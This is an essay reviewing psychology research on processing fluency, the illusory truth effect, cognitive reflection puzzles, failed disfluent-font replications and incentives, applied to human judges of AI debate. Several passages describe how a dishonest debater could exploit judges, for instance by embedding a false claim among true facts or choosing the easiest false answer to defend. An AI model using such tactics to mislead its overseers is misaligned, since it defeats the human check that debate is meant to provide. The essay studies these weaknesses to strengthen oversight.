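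The effect of easy processing also depends on whether people expect it. Reber and Unkelbach describe a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998) that used real words, pronounceable nonsense such as HENSION, and unpronounceable nonsense such as STOFWUS. People read the real words fastest, but they were most likely to mistake a new item for one they had seen before when it was pronounceable nonsense. People expect real words to be easy to read, but when nonsense is unexpectedly easy, they look for an explanation and conclude that they have seen it before. Other experimenters found a similar pattern in judgments of truth, with the strongest effects when a legible statement followed a run of less legible ones.

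A debate resembles the mixed list because the judge reads an easy argument and a hard one side by side. This should make differences in ease more noticeable than if each judge read only one argument.

### Discounting ease

As with other cues, people rely less on ease when they know it comes from something irrelevant. Reber and Unkelbach note that people often guess that a city they recognise is larger than one they don't, but drop this rule for a place like Chernobyl, which they know is famous for something other than its size. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) told participants about the repetition effect and asked them to prevent it, which reduced the effect.

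Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, also found that warnings reduced how much repetition increased perceived truth. They then placed unfamiliar statements among either obviously true or obviously false ones. People rated the unfamiliar statements as truer when the surrounding statements were true, whether the unfamiliar ones were repeated or new. A dishonest debater might therefore make a false claim more believable by surrounding it with uncontroversial facts, and a warning about repetition would not address this.

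Discounting the ease of an argument is harder for a debate judge than for the participants in these experiments, because a judge may know that both debaters write persuasively without knowing how much of the ease comes from good writing and how much from the argument making sense. Developers also can't easily pick out judges who are less susceptible. When Calio and colleagues measured the same people twice, about a week apart, the size of a person's repetition effect the first time barely predicted its size the second time.

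### When ease is good evidence

Relying on ease can be reasonable. Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that 80% of true statements but only 50% of false ones feel easy. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an easy statement is true is

P(true | easy) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62

Someone who accepted every easy statement and rejected every hard one would be right 65% of the time, which is better than guessing.

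Reber and Unkelbach defend the use of ease as a sign of truth by assuming instead that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The two percentages then cancel, leaving the share of truths among the statements a person has met before. If that share is 90%, an easy statement is 90% likely to be true. They expect the share to be high because people mostly say what they believe. Also, a question such as the height of the Great Pyramid has one correct answer and countless wrong ones, so any particular wrong answer is less likely to be repeated.

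This argument gives people a reason to trust claims they have met before, but it doesn't help them choose between two claims they have just heard equally often. Ease cannot separate truths from falsehoods when both are equally easy to process, which may well be the usual situation on hard questions. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach cite, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements and called 59% of the repeated ones true. Whether a statement was true made no difference to their answers.

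*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more improves accuracy, provided that the source is credible but sometimes makes mistakes. To see why this could be so, suppose a friend answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the friend's mistakes are independent. An answer heard once is 80% likely to be true. If the friend gives the same answer on a second occasion, that rises to 94%, because the friend would have to have been wrong both times for it to be false. But a debater who has to defend an assigned answer will repeat it whether or not it is true, so the repetition gives the judge no evidence that it is true.

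The same problem affects ease in general. The table shows how the 62% figure changes when a speaker can make false claims feel easier to process.

| True statements that feel easy | False statements that feel easy | Chance that an easy statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 65% | 55% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 46% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |

If false claims feel easy as often as true ones, ease is not evidence of truth, and if they feel easy more often, ease counts against a claim. Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns as exceptions to their argument. There are many falsehoods for each truth, which in ordinary life keeps any one falsehood from being repeated often. In debate this can help the liar, because a debater who is free to choose a false answer can pick the one that is easiest to defend, while the honest debater can only defend the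 true one.

### A head start or faster evidence

When people call a repeated statement true, they may have leaned towards "true" before considering it, or the statement itself may have seemed better supported. Counting "true" answers can't distinguish these explanations, since either would increase the count, but response times can help.

The diffusion model treats a quick judgment as a running tally of noisy evidence. The tally moves up towards "true" or down towards "false", and the person answers when it reaches the upper or lower limit. A bias towards "true" means the tally starts closer to the upper limit. A higher *drift rate* means evidence for "true" builds up faster. The model includes the time spent reading the statement and pressing the key as a separate quantity. Researchers can estimate all of these from people's answers and response times, because a bias mainly adds fast "true"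 answers, whereas the drift rate affects slow answers as well.

This difference affects whether careful judging helps. Suppose a head start alone makes one person say "true" 60% of the time, and a steady drift alone does the same for another person. Both then become more cautious and move their limits twice as far from the midpoint. Under the model's standard equations, the person with the head start now says "true" 55% of the time, because the head start covers a smaller share of the distance, while the person with the drift says it 69% of the time, because the misleading evidence has longer to build up.

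In the first experiment in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, 75 people judged repeated and new statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition gave "true" a head start, raised the drift rate and shortened the time spent on reading and responding. All three effects were weaker after a week. In the second experiment, 81 people read a question they might have seen before and then judged a one-word answer to it. When the researchers modelled only the time people spent on the answer, the head start remained but the difference in drift rate disappeared. That difference returned when they included the time spent reading the question, perhaps because people had begun to gather evidence while they read.

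These judgments take seconds, so the estimates can't be applied directly to a judge who reads a debate for several minutes. Still, if both processes operate there, telling judges to take more care would help against an initial bias toward believing a claim, but it might not help with claims that seem better supported each time they appear.

### If both debaters write equally well

A debater's argument can be easy because of its wording or because of its content, for example because it has few steps or fits what the judge already knows. If the two simply add up, the honest debater's advantage in ease is

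(honest wording − dishonest wording) + (honest content − dishonest content)

If one AI system writes both sides, the first bracket should be close to zero. Research on relative ease supports the same conclusion, since ease has little effect when everything is equally easy. The learned-cue account therefore predicts that polished prose will favour neither debater and that any remaining advantage will come from content.

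In the ice cube debate, for example, "the ice sinks, so the water rises" would match the judge's memories of getting into a bath, no matter how well each side wrote. On the referential account, such memories make the claim seem more true even before anyone has repeated it.

The effects of easy wording on the two sides probably won't cancel exactly, because equally skilled writers don't always produce equally easy text. An argument that depends on a fine distinction needs longer sentences or more of them. Experimenters could measure how much this matters by rewriting only one side of a debate in harder prose, without changing its claims, and checking how much the verdicts change. If the verdicts barely change, but judges still do worse when the truth is complicated, then the wording is not the problem. Even then, judges who prefer the simpler explanation are not necessarily irrational, since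 a simpler explanation is sometimes more likely to be true.

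## Cognitive reflection tests and accounts of two kinds of thinking

People also judge their own answers partly by how easily those answers come to mind. Psychologists study this with puzzles that suggest a wrong answer at once but take only a little work to solve. A debate judge whose first answer is wrong is in a similar position, so it matters what makes people check and change such answers.

### The bat and the ball

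In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents. But if the ball costs x cents, the bat costs x + 100, so

x + (x + 100) = 110, and x = 5

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. With a 10-cent ball, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Kahneman and Frederick, who attribute the error to the way $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and to 10 cents being about the right size for the answer. A careless check can miss the error, because prices of $1.00 and 10 cents add up to the right total, and prices of $1.10 and 10 cents have the right difference. People notice the mistake only if they test both conditions on the same pair of prices.

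People do much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The same shortcut, subtracting 13 from 37, gives 24 cents for the bagel. That leaves 13 cents for the banana, which should be the more expensive of the two, so the answer immediately looks wrong. (The bagel costs 12 cents.) Andrew Meyer, who has studied these puzzles with Frederick, says in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* that they could stop people from giving the intuitive answer only by changing the question so that the easy calculation no longer gave a plausible answer. A dishonest debater would likewise need a false answer that is easy to reach and believable.

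### Frederick's three questions

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, added two more puzzles to make the Cognitive Reflection Test.

| Puzzle | Intuitive answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the ball | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines take to make 100? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake after 48 days. When did they cover half of it? | After 24 days | After 47 days |

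Each machine takes five minutes to make a widget, however many machines are running. The lily pads double every day, so they covered half the lake the day before they covered all of it.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students, in 35 studies. On average they solved 1.24 of the three puzzles, and scores varied widely between places.

| Where | People | Average score | None right | All right |
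|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 61 | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton | 121 | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1,267 | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
| University of Toledo | 138 | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |
| All locations | 3,428 | 1.24 | 33% | 17% |

Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answers come first. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 to write 10. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Both guesses were far too high, but the people who got it wrong were less aware that a mistake was possible.

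Men averaged 1.47 and women 1.03, although women did slightly better on a general ability test in the same sessions. The gap remained when Frederick controlled for scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance exam. Women more often gave the intuitive wrong answer, while men's mistakes were more varied, such as 20 or 500 minutes for the widgets problem. Frederick concluded that men were more likely to reflect on their answers, but when asked, women said they deliberated longer.

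### Reflection, arithmetic or practice

Frederick meant the test to measure whether people can and do resist the first answer that comes to mind. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* similarly argues that the test measures a tendency to save mental effort, which intelligence tests miss because their questions don't prompt an intuitive wrong answer in the same way.

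But the puzzles are also maths problems. In Frederick's data, test scores correlated at 0.46 with SAT mathematics scores, 0.24 with SAT verbal scores, and 0.22 with a questionnaire about enjoying thinking, though such questionnaires depend on people describing themselves accurately. Byrd adds in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that maths-based reflection tests were related to people's moral decisions in the same way as an ordinary maths test, while logic-based reflection tests were not.

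Another problem is that many participants in online studies have seen the puzzles before. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* evaluates a newer set of questions that fewer of them have seen and that depend less on arithmetic. One question, which needs no arithmetic, is what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. Many people first think "first", but the answer is "second".

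To distinguish people who hadn't checked their answer from people who couldn't solve the problem, Meyer and Frederick told those who had answered 10 that this was wrong and let them try again. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) quotes their names for the groups. The "reflective" solve the puzzle on the first try, the "careless" switch to 5 after the correction, and the "hopeless" can't or won't find the answer even then. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish the last two groups, though a debate could help the careless a great deal and the hopeless hardly at all.

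### What makes people check

The usual explanation of the bat-and-ball error is *default-interventionist* theory. As Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) describe it, fast Type 1 thinking always produces the intuitive answer first, and slower Type 2 thinking may then correct it. If so, people who answer 5 cents must have thought of 10 cents first and rejected it.

Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave some people two seconds to judge whether an argument was logically valid and let others take as long as they liked. The hurried group made more mistakes, as the theory predicts. But Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, point out that this shows only that right answers take time. People in the unhurried group may have reasoned carefully from the start, without considering the wrong answer. The effect of hurrying people also seems modest. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow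 thinking*, cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limiting people's chance to deliberate lowered accuracy on classic reasoning problems from 62% to 52%.

The theory also has to explain what prompts people to check their intuitive answers. A common suggestion is that people switch to Type 2 thinking when its answer conflicts with the intuitive one. De Neys objects that this is circular, because if only Type 2 thinking can work out the right answer, people must already have used it before they can notice a conflict.

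Valerie Thompson's account avoids the circle, because in it a feeling prompts people to check their answer. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define the *feeling of rightness* as how right the first solution that comes to mind feels. Thompson and colleagues studied it in 2011 with a two-response method, in which people give the first answer they think of, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they want to give a final answer. The weaker the feeling, the more likely they were to change their answer. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), answers that came faster also felt more right. If this account is correct, ease can make a wrong answer attractive and also remove the urge to check it.

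The evidence that ease itself produces the feeling of rightness is weaker. For instance, an easy problem could produce both a fast answer and a strong feeling. In *Speed of Response does not Affect Feelings of Rightness in Reasoning*, Stewart tested whether the speed of the whole response affects the feeling and concluded that it does not. That leaves open how much the feeling depends on how easily the answer comes to mind.

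In a debate, the opponent can prompt the judge to check a belief that the judge feels no need to check. De Neys notes that the circularity problem disappears when people get outside feedback that their answer is wrong. A judge who feels sure that melting ice raises the water level has no reason to examine that belief until the honest debater objects. But that confidence may also make the judge read the objection less carefully.

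### People who are right the first time

Bago and De Neys used the two-response method to test whether people who answer correctly start with the wrong answer. They used two kinds of problem. In one, a person drawn at random from a group of, for example, 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers is described as strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but a technician is more likely because the group has so many more of them. In the other, people judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, "roses are flowers" does not follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water", even though it is true.

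In all four experiments, people had to give their first answer as fast as they could. In some experiments they also had a three-second limit, had to remember a pattern of dots while answering, or both. The table shows how often each combination of first and final answers occurred.

| First answer, then final answer | Group-size problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
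| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When the final answer was right, the first answer had also been right in 75% of cases for the group-size problems and 88% for the logic problems. People who started out wrong corrected themselves on the second look only 15% of the time on the group-size problems and 11% on the logic problems. Some people also abandoned a right answer, so accuracy rose only from 33% to 40% on the group-size problems and from 46% to 48% on the logic problems.

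Since each question had two options, a guess would be right half the time. Bago and De Neys checked for guessing with control problems whose intuitive answer was also correct. People got both answers right on 90% of the group-size controls and 73% of the logic controls, so they can't have been guessing throughout. The lower figure means they may still have guessed on some of the logic problems.

Even people who answer wrongly often seem to sense a difficulty. In one problem, people win a prize if they draw a red marble, and they can draw from a tray of 10 marbles with one red or a tray of 100 with nine red. The small tray offers the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In another version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so the intuitive choice is also correct. According to De Neys, people who choose wrongly on problems like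 the first version tend to take longer and feel less confident than people do on problems like the second, though some researchers have failed to find this. The honest debater may therefore be able to build on a doubt the judge already has.

Bago and De Neys conclude that people have several intuitions of different strength, including logical ones, and that the strongest usually wins. *The smart intuitor* later added evidence that good intuitions matter, finding that greater cognitive capacity predicted right first answers rather than later corrections. Beucler (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, extended the method to questions with a false premise. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's. Beucler's experiments suggest that people who miss the error can still sense it, and that overcoming it doesn't require deliberate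 correction.

Meyer doubts that many people solve the bat-and-ball problem intuitively. People who solve it take much longer than those who don't, and far fewer succeed under time pressure. Many of the "intuitive" solutions in earlier work came after people had seen several versions of the problem, so they may have been quickly applying a method they had just learned. Byrd had people think aloud while solving reflection problems and estimates that between 20% and 80% of correct answers came without reflection, depending on the problem. The rates were highest for the bat-and-ball problem, which is hard to reconcile with Meyer's view.

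Both sides report that extra time does little to help most people who start out wrong. Meyer says that encouraging people to slow down barely raises the success rate. So more time probably won't help a judge much unless the debate also gives them something new to think about.

### Hints that fail

In a 2023 paper, *The formation and revision of intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick used 59 studies with more than 70,000 participants to test how much help people need to solve the bat-and-ball problem. In one version, with prices in dollars instead of cents, they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5. Most still answered $10. In another, they stated that the answer was $5 and told people to enter the number 5, but 23% still got it wrong, according to Marginal Revolution. Byrd reports that when the researchers told online participants that 10 cents was incorrect, nearly half gave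 it again.

Some of these people were probably not reading, or were joking. Copying a 5 takes no arithmetic, so the 23% may roughly measure inattention. A similar share of the stubborn answers in the other versions could have the same cause. Marginal Revolution describes a version that paid people for correct answers as desirable but unlikely to change the overall results.

The result of another experiment is harder to attribute to inattention. Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and had another group work out the prices from the usual puzzle. They then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group said they did, but three-quarters of those who had come up with $100 and $10 themselves tried to argue that they did.

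Being worse at subtraction can't fully explain why people defended the wrong prices. Most of the second group gave the wrong prices, and three-quarters of those people defended them, which is more than a third of the whole group. If they were just bad at subtraction, about as many people in the first group should have made the same mistake. Giving an answer seems to have changed how people handled a subtraction they could otherwise do. Meyer's explanation is that making a mistake often corrupts the reasoning that would have exposed it.

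This makes it harder for an honest debater to persuade a judge who has already worked out a wrong answer. Judges may do better to hear both sides before they commit to an answer, although researchers then can't measure how much the debate changed the judges' minds. But the hints were much weaker than a good argument, because they only told people what the answer was or might be. A debater can point out that a 10-cent ball makes the total $1.20. People who reject "5" on its own might accept it if an opponent or someone in a group discussion explained why it is right.

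### Reflection and telling true from false

People who score higher on cognitive reflection tests also tend to be better at recognising what is true outside puzzles. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) found that they were better at telling real news headlines from fake ones, including when the headlines suited their politics. *Cognitive Reflection Predicts Science Understanding* (Shtulman and McCallum, 2014) found that they also tended to have a better understanding of scientific ideas that conflict with intuition.

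Such ideas stay difficult even for people who have learned them. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) reports that people judge counterintuitive scientific statements, such as "bubbles have weight", more slowly and less accurately than closely matched intuitive ones. This would handicap an honest debater in the ice cube debate, who relies on facts about weight and volume that the judge may know but not readily use.

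Reflection does not seem to protect people from believing a statement more when it is repeated. In *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,196 people, using trivia in six and political headlines in the seventh. They had reason to expect either a weaker or a stronger effect in analytic and able people. Analytic people might question a statement that feels familiar, which would weaken the effect, but able people might take in more at the first reading and so find the statement easier the second time, which would strengthen it. Repetition raised belief in all seven studies, and across them neither reflection scores nor intelligence reliably affected the size of the increase.

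But Calio and colleagues found that a person's repetition effect is too unstable to correlate strongly with anything, so studies could have missed a modest protective effect.

These findings are consistent with the ones on news. Suppose a reflective person rates true statements 5 out of 7 and false ones 3, and a less reflective person rates them 4.5 and 3.5. If repetition adds half a point to every rating, the reflective person is still better at telling true from false, even though repetition has affected both people equally.

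Experiments on news also show that people are not generally gullible. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, which covers 194,438 people in 40 countries, compared errors in people's ratings of true and false news. On a scale where false news should score 0 and true news 1, false news averaged 0.36 and true news 0.60, so true news was rated 0.40 too low and false news 0.36 too high. In the full analysis, people doubted true news more than they believed false news by d = 0.32. This general scepticism is a response bias, like the readiness to say "true" that repetition produces, but in the opposite direction.

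The scepticism was stronger in studies that showed headlines with pictures, whereas in Newman's experiments photos made trivia more believable. Pfänder and Altay compared different studies, many of which used imitation Facebook posts, so the social media format may have made people more wary.

A judge's general scepticism should matter less in a debate, where doubting both sides equally still leaves a choice between them. A bias towards one side's claim matters more. In the news experiments, scepticism was higher by d = 0.78 for headlines that went against people's politics than for headlines that suited them. Pfänder and Altay calculate scepticism from the ratings of true and false news together, so this amounts to a shift of about 0.39 for each kind. The gap between true and false news is d = 1.12, so a true headline that people dislike should still beat a false one that they like, by roughly

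1.12 − 0.39 = 0.73

This is encouraging for honest debaters, but the false headlines were taken from fact-checkers, and false news is often sensational in ways that readers can spot. If a debate question is so hard that the judge can barely tell the true answer from the false one, a bias of 0.39 could decide the verdict.

### Choosing judges by their scores

Developers might want to recruit only judges who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. How much they would gain depends on the correlation between test scores and accuracy in judging debates. Suppose that judges average 60% correct, that their individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the correlation is 0.2. In Frederick's sample, a perfect score is about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Judges with perfect scores would then be expected to reach

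60 + 0.2 × 1.6 × 10 = 63%

With a correlation of 0.4, the figure is 66%. Developers would have to turn away five out of six candidates to get this gain, and familiarity with the puzzles would make the scores less useful. The selected group would also be less balanced, since two-thirds of the people with perfect scores in Frederick's data were men.

A correlation between cognitive reflection scores and judging accuracy can be good enough for selecting judges without showing how to train them. If high scorers judge better because they know more mathematics or have better first intuitions, teaching other judges to pause and reflect won't give them the same advantage.

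The test also measures whether people find the mistake by themselves, which a debate judge doesn't have to do. The honest debater points it out, and the judge has to recognise that the correction is right. A more relevant test would therefore let candidates change their answer after hearing the objection, to distinguish those who were careless from those who can't recognise a correct objection. Better still, developers could have candidates judge practice debates with known answers, including some in which the objection is wrong, to identify those who accept every objection.

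## Attempts to make people think harder

If people get puzzles wrong because they don't check their first answer, anything that makes them stop and check should help. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre proposed that an easy way to do this was to make the problem hard to read. They thought people would mistake the effort of reading for difficulty in the problem, trust their first answer less and switch to Type 2 thinking. If they were right, a hard-to-read font might make debate judges more careful.

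### The hard-to-read font

Alter and colleagues recruited 40 Princeton students at the campus centre and gave them the three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Half the students got black 12-point print and half got pale grey 10-point italics. Students with clear print solved 1.90 puzzles on average and students with pale print solved 2.45 (d = 0.71), according to *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015). Collins, in *The study that just won't die*, reports that 10% of students with clear print and 65% with pale print solved all three.

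In another experiment, 41 people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. On the moderately difficult problems, people were right 64% of the time when the font was hard to read and 42% when it was easy to read. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect as d = 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 1.25.

The font result appeared in bestselling books by Daniel Kahneman and Malcolm Gladwell. People still repeat it, and Collins has been objecting to this for almost ten years.

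### What happened when others tried it

Valerie Thompson's group was among the first to report, in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, that they could not straightforwardly reproduce the gain. Meyer and colleagues then pooled the original font experiment with Thompson's three and 13 new ones. The intervals in the table are approximate and based on the group sizes.

| Experiment | People | Score, clear print | Score, hard print | d | 95% interval |
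|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter, Princeton | 40 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.35 |
| Thompson, Israeli university | 150 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.57 |
| Thompson, Canadians online | 282 | 1.17 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.37 to 0.09 |
| Thompson, Canadian university | 164 | 1.15 | 0.94 | −0.19 | −0.50 to 0.12 |
| Largest new experiment, online | 5,191 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| All 17 together | 7,367 | 1.43 | 1.42 | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 |

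Only the Princeton experiment found a statistically significant gain. An effect a quarter as large would almost certainly have shown up in the pooled data, and the results vary about as much as they would by chance.

Hard-to-read fonts did not help people solve the logic problems either. Klein and colleagues tested 6,935 people and found an effect of d = −0.03, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.01. Alter's group had asked them to focus on English-speaking participants in laboratories, because people at home can zoom in on small print. Among those 2,580 people, the effect was also −0.03. (The paper prints the same interval for this smaller group, which looks like a mistake. It should be roughly −0.11 to 0.05.) *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

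### How 40 students can mislead

With 20 people in each group, random assignment alone can easily shift d by 0.3 in either direction, and d has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A small effect can therefore reach significance only if the experiment overestimates it. If the true effect were 0.1, a significant gain would overstate it at least sixfold. If 40 teams each tested a useless trick, on average one would find a significant gain, and that team would have the most exciting result to publish.

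In the Princeton experiment, the whole gain came from the puzzle about machines and widgets, which 4 of 20 students solved with clear print and 16 of 20 with pale print. The pale-print group did slightly worse on the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and colleagues note that half of another 300 Princeton students solved the widgets puzzle. If half of the clear-print group had solved it too, the overall difference would have been far from significant. Meyer and colleagues doubt that anyone would then have run the replications.

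They put the result down to chance, but a gap of 4 against 16 on one of three puzzles should turn up by chance only about once in a thousand such experiments. Perhaps something else affected those students. The gap hasn't shown up again. Across all 17 experiments, 45% of people solved the widgets puzzle in clear print and 46% in hard print.

### The defence

Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied in 2013 that the puzzles were too hard for less select students, who couldn't solve them however long they thought. Thompson's group had indeed seen a benefit among its most able participants, but pointed out that its Israeli students solved about two-thirds of the puzzles, much like the Princeton sample, and still showed no clear overall gain.

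Meyer and colleagues found no benefit from hard print among able people. Yale students solved an average of 2.16 of the three puzzles with clear print and 2.09 with hard print. In two other experiments, the researchers told everyone after their first attempt that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Of 5,325 people, 2,145 then got all three puzzles right, so they evidently had the ability to solve them. On their first attempt, these people had averaged 2.46 with clear print and 2.45 with hard print. This seems to answer the objection about ability directly.

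The hard font also seems to have been hard enough to read. On a five-point scale of reading difficulty, people in the largest replication rated the hard font 3.7 and the normal one 1.8. The ratings for the original fonts were 3.1 and 1.5.

Hard-to-read print might still make people think more, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Thompson's group found longer thinking times in three of four experiments, even after allowing for slower reading. In the pooled data, the typical time rose from 50 to 53 seconds. But people were no less confident in their answers, and in one experiment their pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort, didn't widen. Thompson's group suspects that most people spent the extra time justifying the answer they already had, which would make a judge slower but no more accurate.

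A few other effects of hard-to-read print have held up, but only weakly. Meyer and Frederick reproduced an effect on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question. In 2015 it also seemed that hard-to-read fonts might help memory. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues later found no such benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to improve memory, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*.

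### Delays, reminders and small payments

Hard-to-read print is one of many ways to prompt reflection. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, compared eight others in an online experiment with 3,667 people. The experiment also included attempts to make people more intuitive. Everyone answered five questions: the three classic puzzles, a logic problem with a believable but invalid conclusion, and a probability question.

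| Prompt | Average score out of 5 | d against no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | – |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.26 | 0.01 |
| Forced 10-second wait | 2.22 | −0.01 |
| Forced 20-second wait | 2.29 | 0.02 |
| Writing about a time when careful reasoning paid off | 2.35 | 0.06 |
| 20 pence for each right answer | 2.53 | 0.18 |
| Written reason for each answer | 2.55 | 0.19 |
| Short training | 2.75 | 0.31 |
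| Longer training | 3.17 | 0.58 |

With about 200 people per prompt, each d could be off by roughly 0.17, so waiting may still have a small benefit. The waits were also short. But the results do show that a pause and an on-screen reminder to consider the answer carefully add little by themselves.

People instructed to rely on reason reported doing so much more than the comparison group did (d = 0.93), but the two groups' scores were practically the same. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on judges' own reports to tell whether an instruction to think carefully has worked.

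### A month's income for the right answer

Twenty pence is a small incentive, and *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) describes a much stronger test with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some could earn an ordinary laboratory bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others about $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

One of the problems concerned breast cancer screening. About 10 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the test detects 8 of them. It also gives a positive result for 95 of the 990 healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore

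8 / (8 + 95) = 7.8%

Most people give a much higher figure, because they overlook how many healthy women there are. In another problem, people had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "every card with an even number is green on the other side." The researchers gave each problem in an abstract form and in a more familiar one, which used counts instead of percentages, or drinkers in a bar instead of cards.

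| Problem | Right with ordinary bonus | Change with huge bonus (points) | Largest gain compatible with the data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection puzzles | 38% | +10 | 18 |
| Screening and similar, percentages | 11% | −3 | 4 |
| Screening and similar, counts | 25% | +8 | 18 |
| Rule about cards | 19% | −5 | 3 |
| Rule about drinkers | 59% | +3 | 14 |

The students with the huge bonus spent 39% longer on the problems, so they clearly cared about the money. But only the gain on the reflection puzzles was statistically reliable, and about half the answers to those puzzles were still wrong. The huge bonus also did not reduce anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on people's estimates. Researchers and students whom Enke and colleagues asked to forecast the results had expected performance to be about a quarter better with the huge bonus than with the ordinary one.

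Enke and colleagues think that people often lack "the right way of looking at the problem", which fits the pattern in the table. Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can check with simple arithmetic, so effort can help. But someone who never thinks of counting the healthy women can spend a long time on the screening problem without solving it. In these data, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy.

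The students also rated their confidence in their answers to the reflection puzzles at 6.2 out of 7 on average, though only 39% of those answers were right. Higher stakes barely changed their confidence.

### Training and written reasons

The longer training in the comparison by Isler and Yilmaz began with three questions that people often get wrong: the Moses question, a group-size problem like the one about technicians and boxers, and whether sharks or horses kill more people. After each question, people saw the right answer and an explanation of the mistake. They then wrote four sentences about what they had learned. The short version left out the detailed explanations and the writing, and produced about half the gain.

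Every test screen in both versions included a reminder to reconsider. Since the forced waits came with a similar reminder and had no effect, the improvement probably came from the training itself. It's harder to say whether the explanations or the writing made the longer version better.

The method had succeeded once before. In *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020) found an effect of d = 0.52 among 1,748 people, who were split into different groups and took a reflection test with less arithmetic. They caution that the training may only have taught people to read test questions more carefully. People also took the test straight after the training, so these experiments don't show how long the benefit lasts.

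None of this training taught the exact rule that a test question needed. Teaching that rule would presumably work even better on the questions where it applies, and Meyer's observation that people solve the bat-and-ball problem quickly after seeing several versions of it supports this. But a specific rule helps only when the right kind of question comes up.

The evidence on giving reasons is more mixed. Having people write a reason for each answer raised scores by d = 0.47 in the 2020 experiment but only 0.19 in the later one. Adding written reasons to the training brought no clear extra benefit. Isler and colleagues also cite studies in which having to justify decisions had no effect or made them worse, especially when people had a motive to reach a particular conclusion.

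Asking for reasons may also help less when people have already committed to a quick answer. Isler and Yilmaz had another group answer each question under time pressure, then wait ten seconds, reconsider and write a reason. The group's final answers averaged 2.22, no better than those of people given no prompt. People who wrote a reason without first committing to a quick answer averaged 2.55. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it fits the other evidence that people defend a wrong answer once they have given it.

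### Preparing a debate judge

There is no longer a good case for printing debates in a hard-to-read font. Doing so could also cause harm if one side's text ended up harder to read than the other's, because people tend to believe the claim that is easier to read. Paying judges well may keep them from skimming, but the Nairobi results suggest that it won't help much with a question they don't know how to approach.

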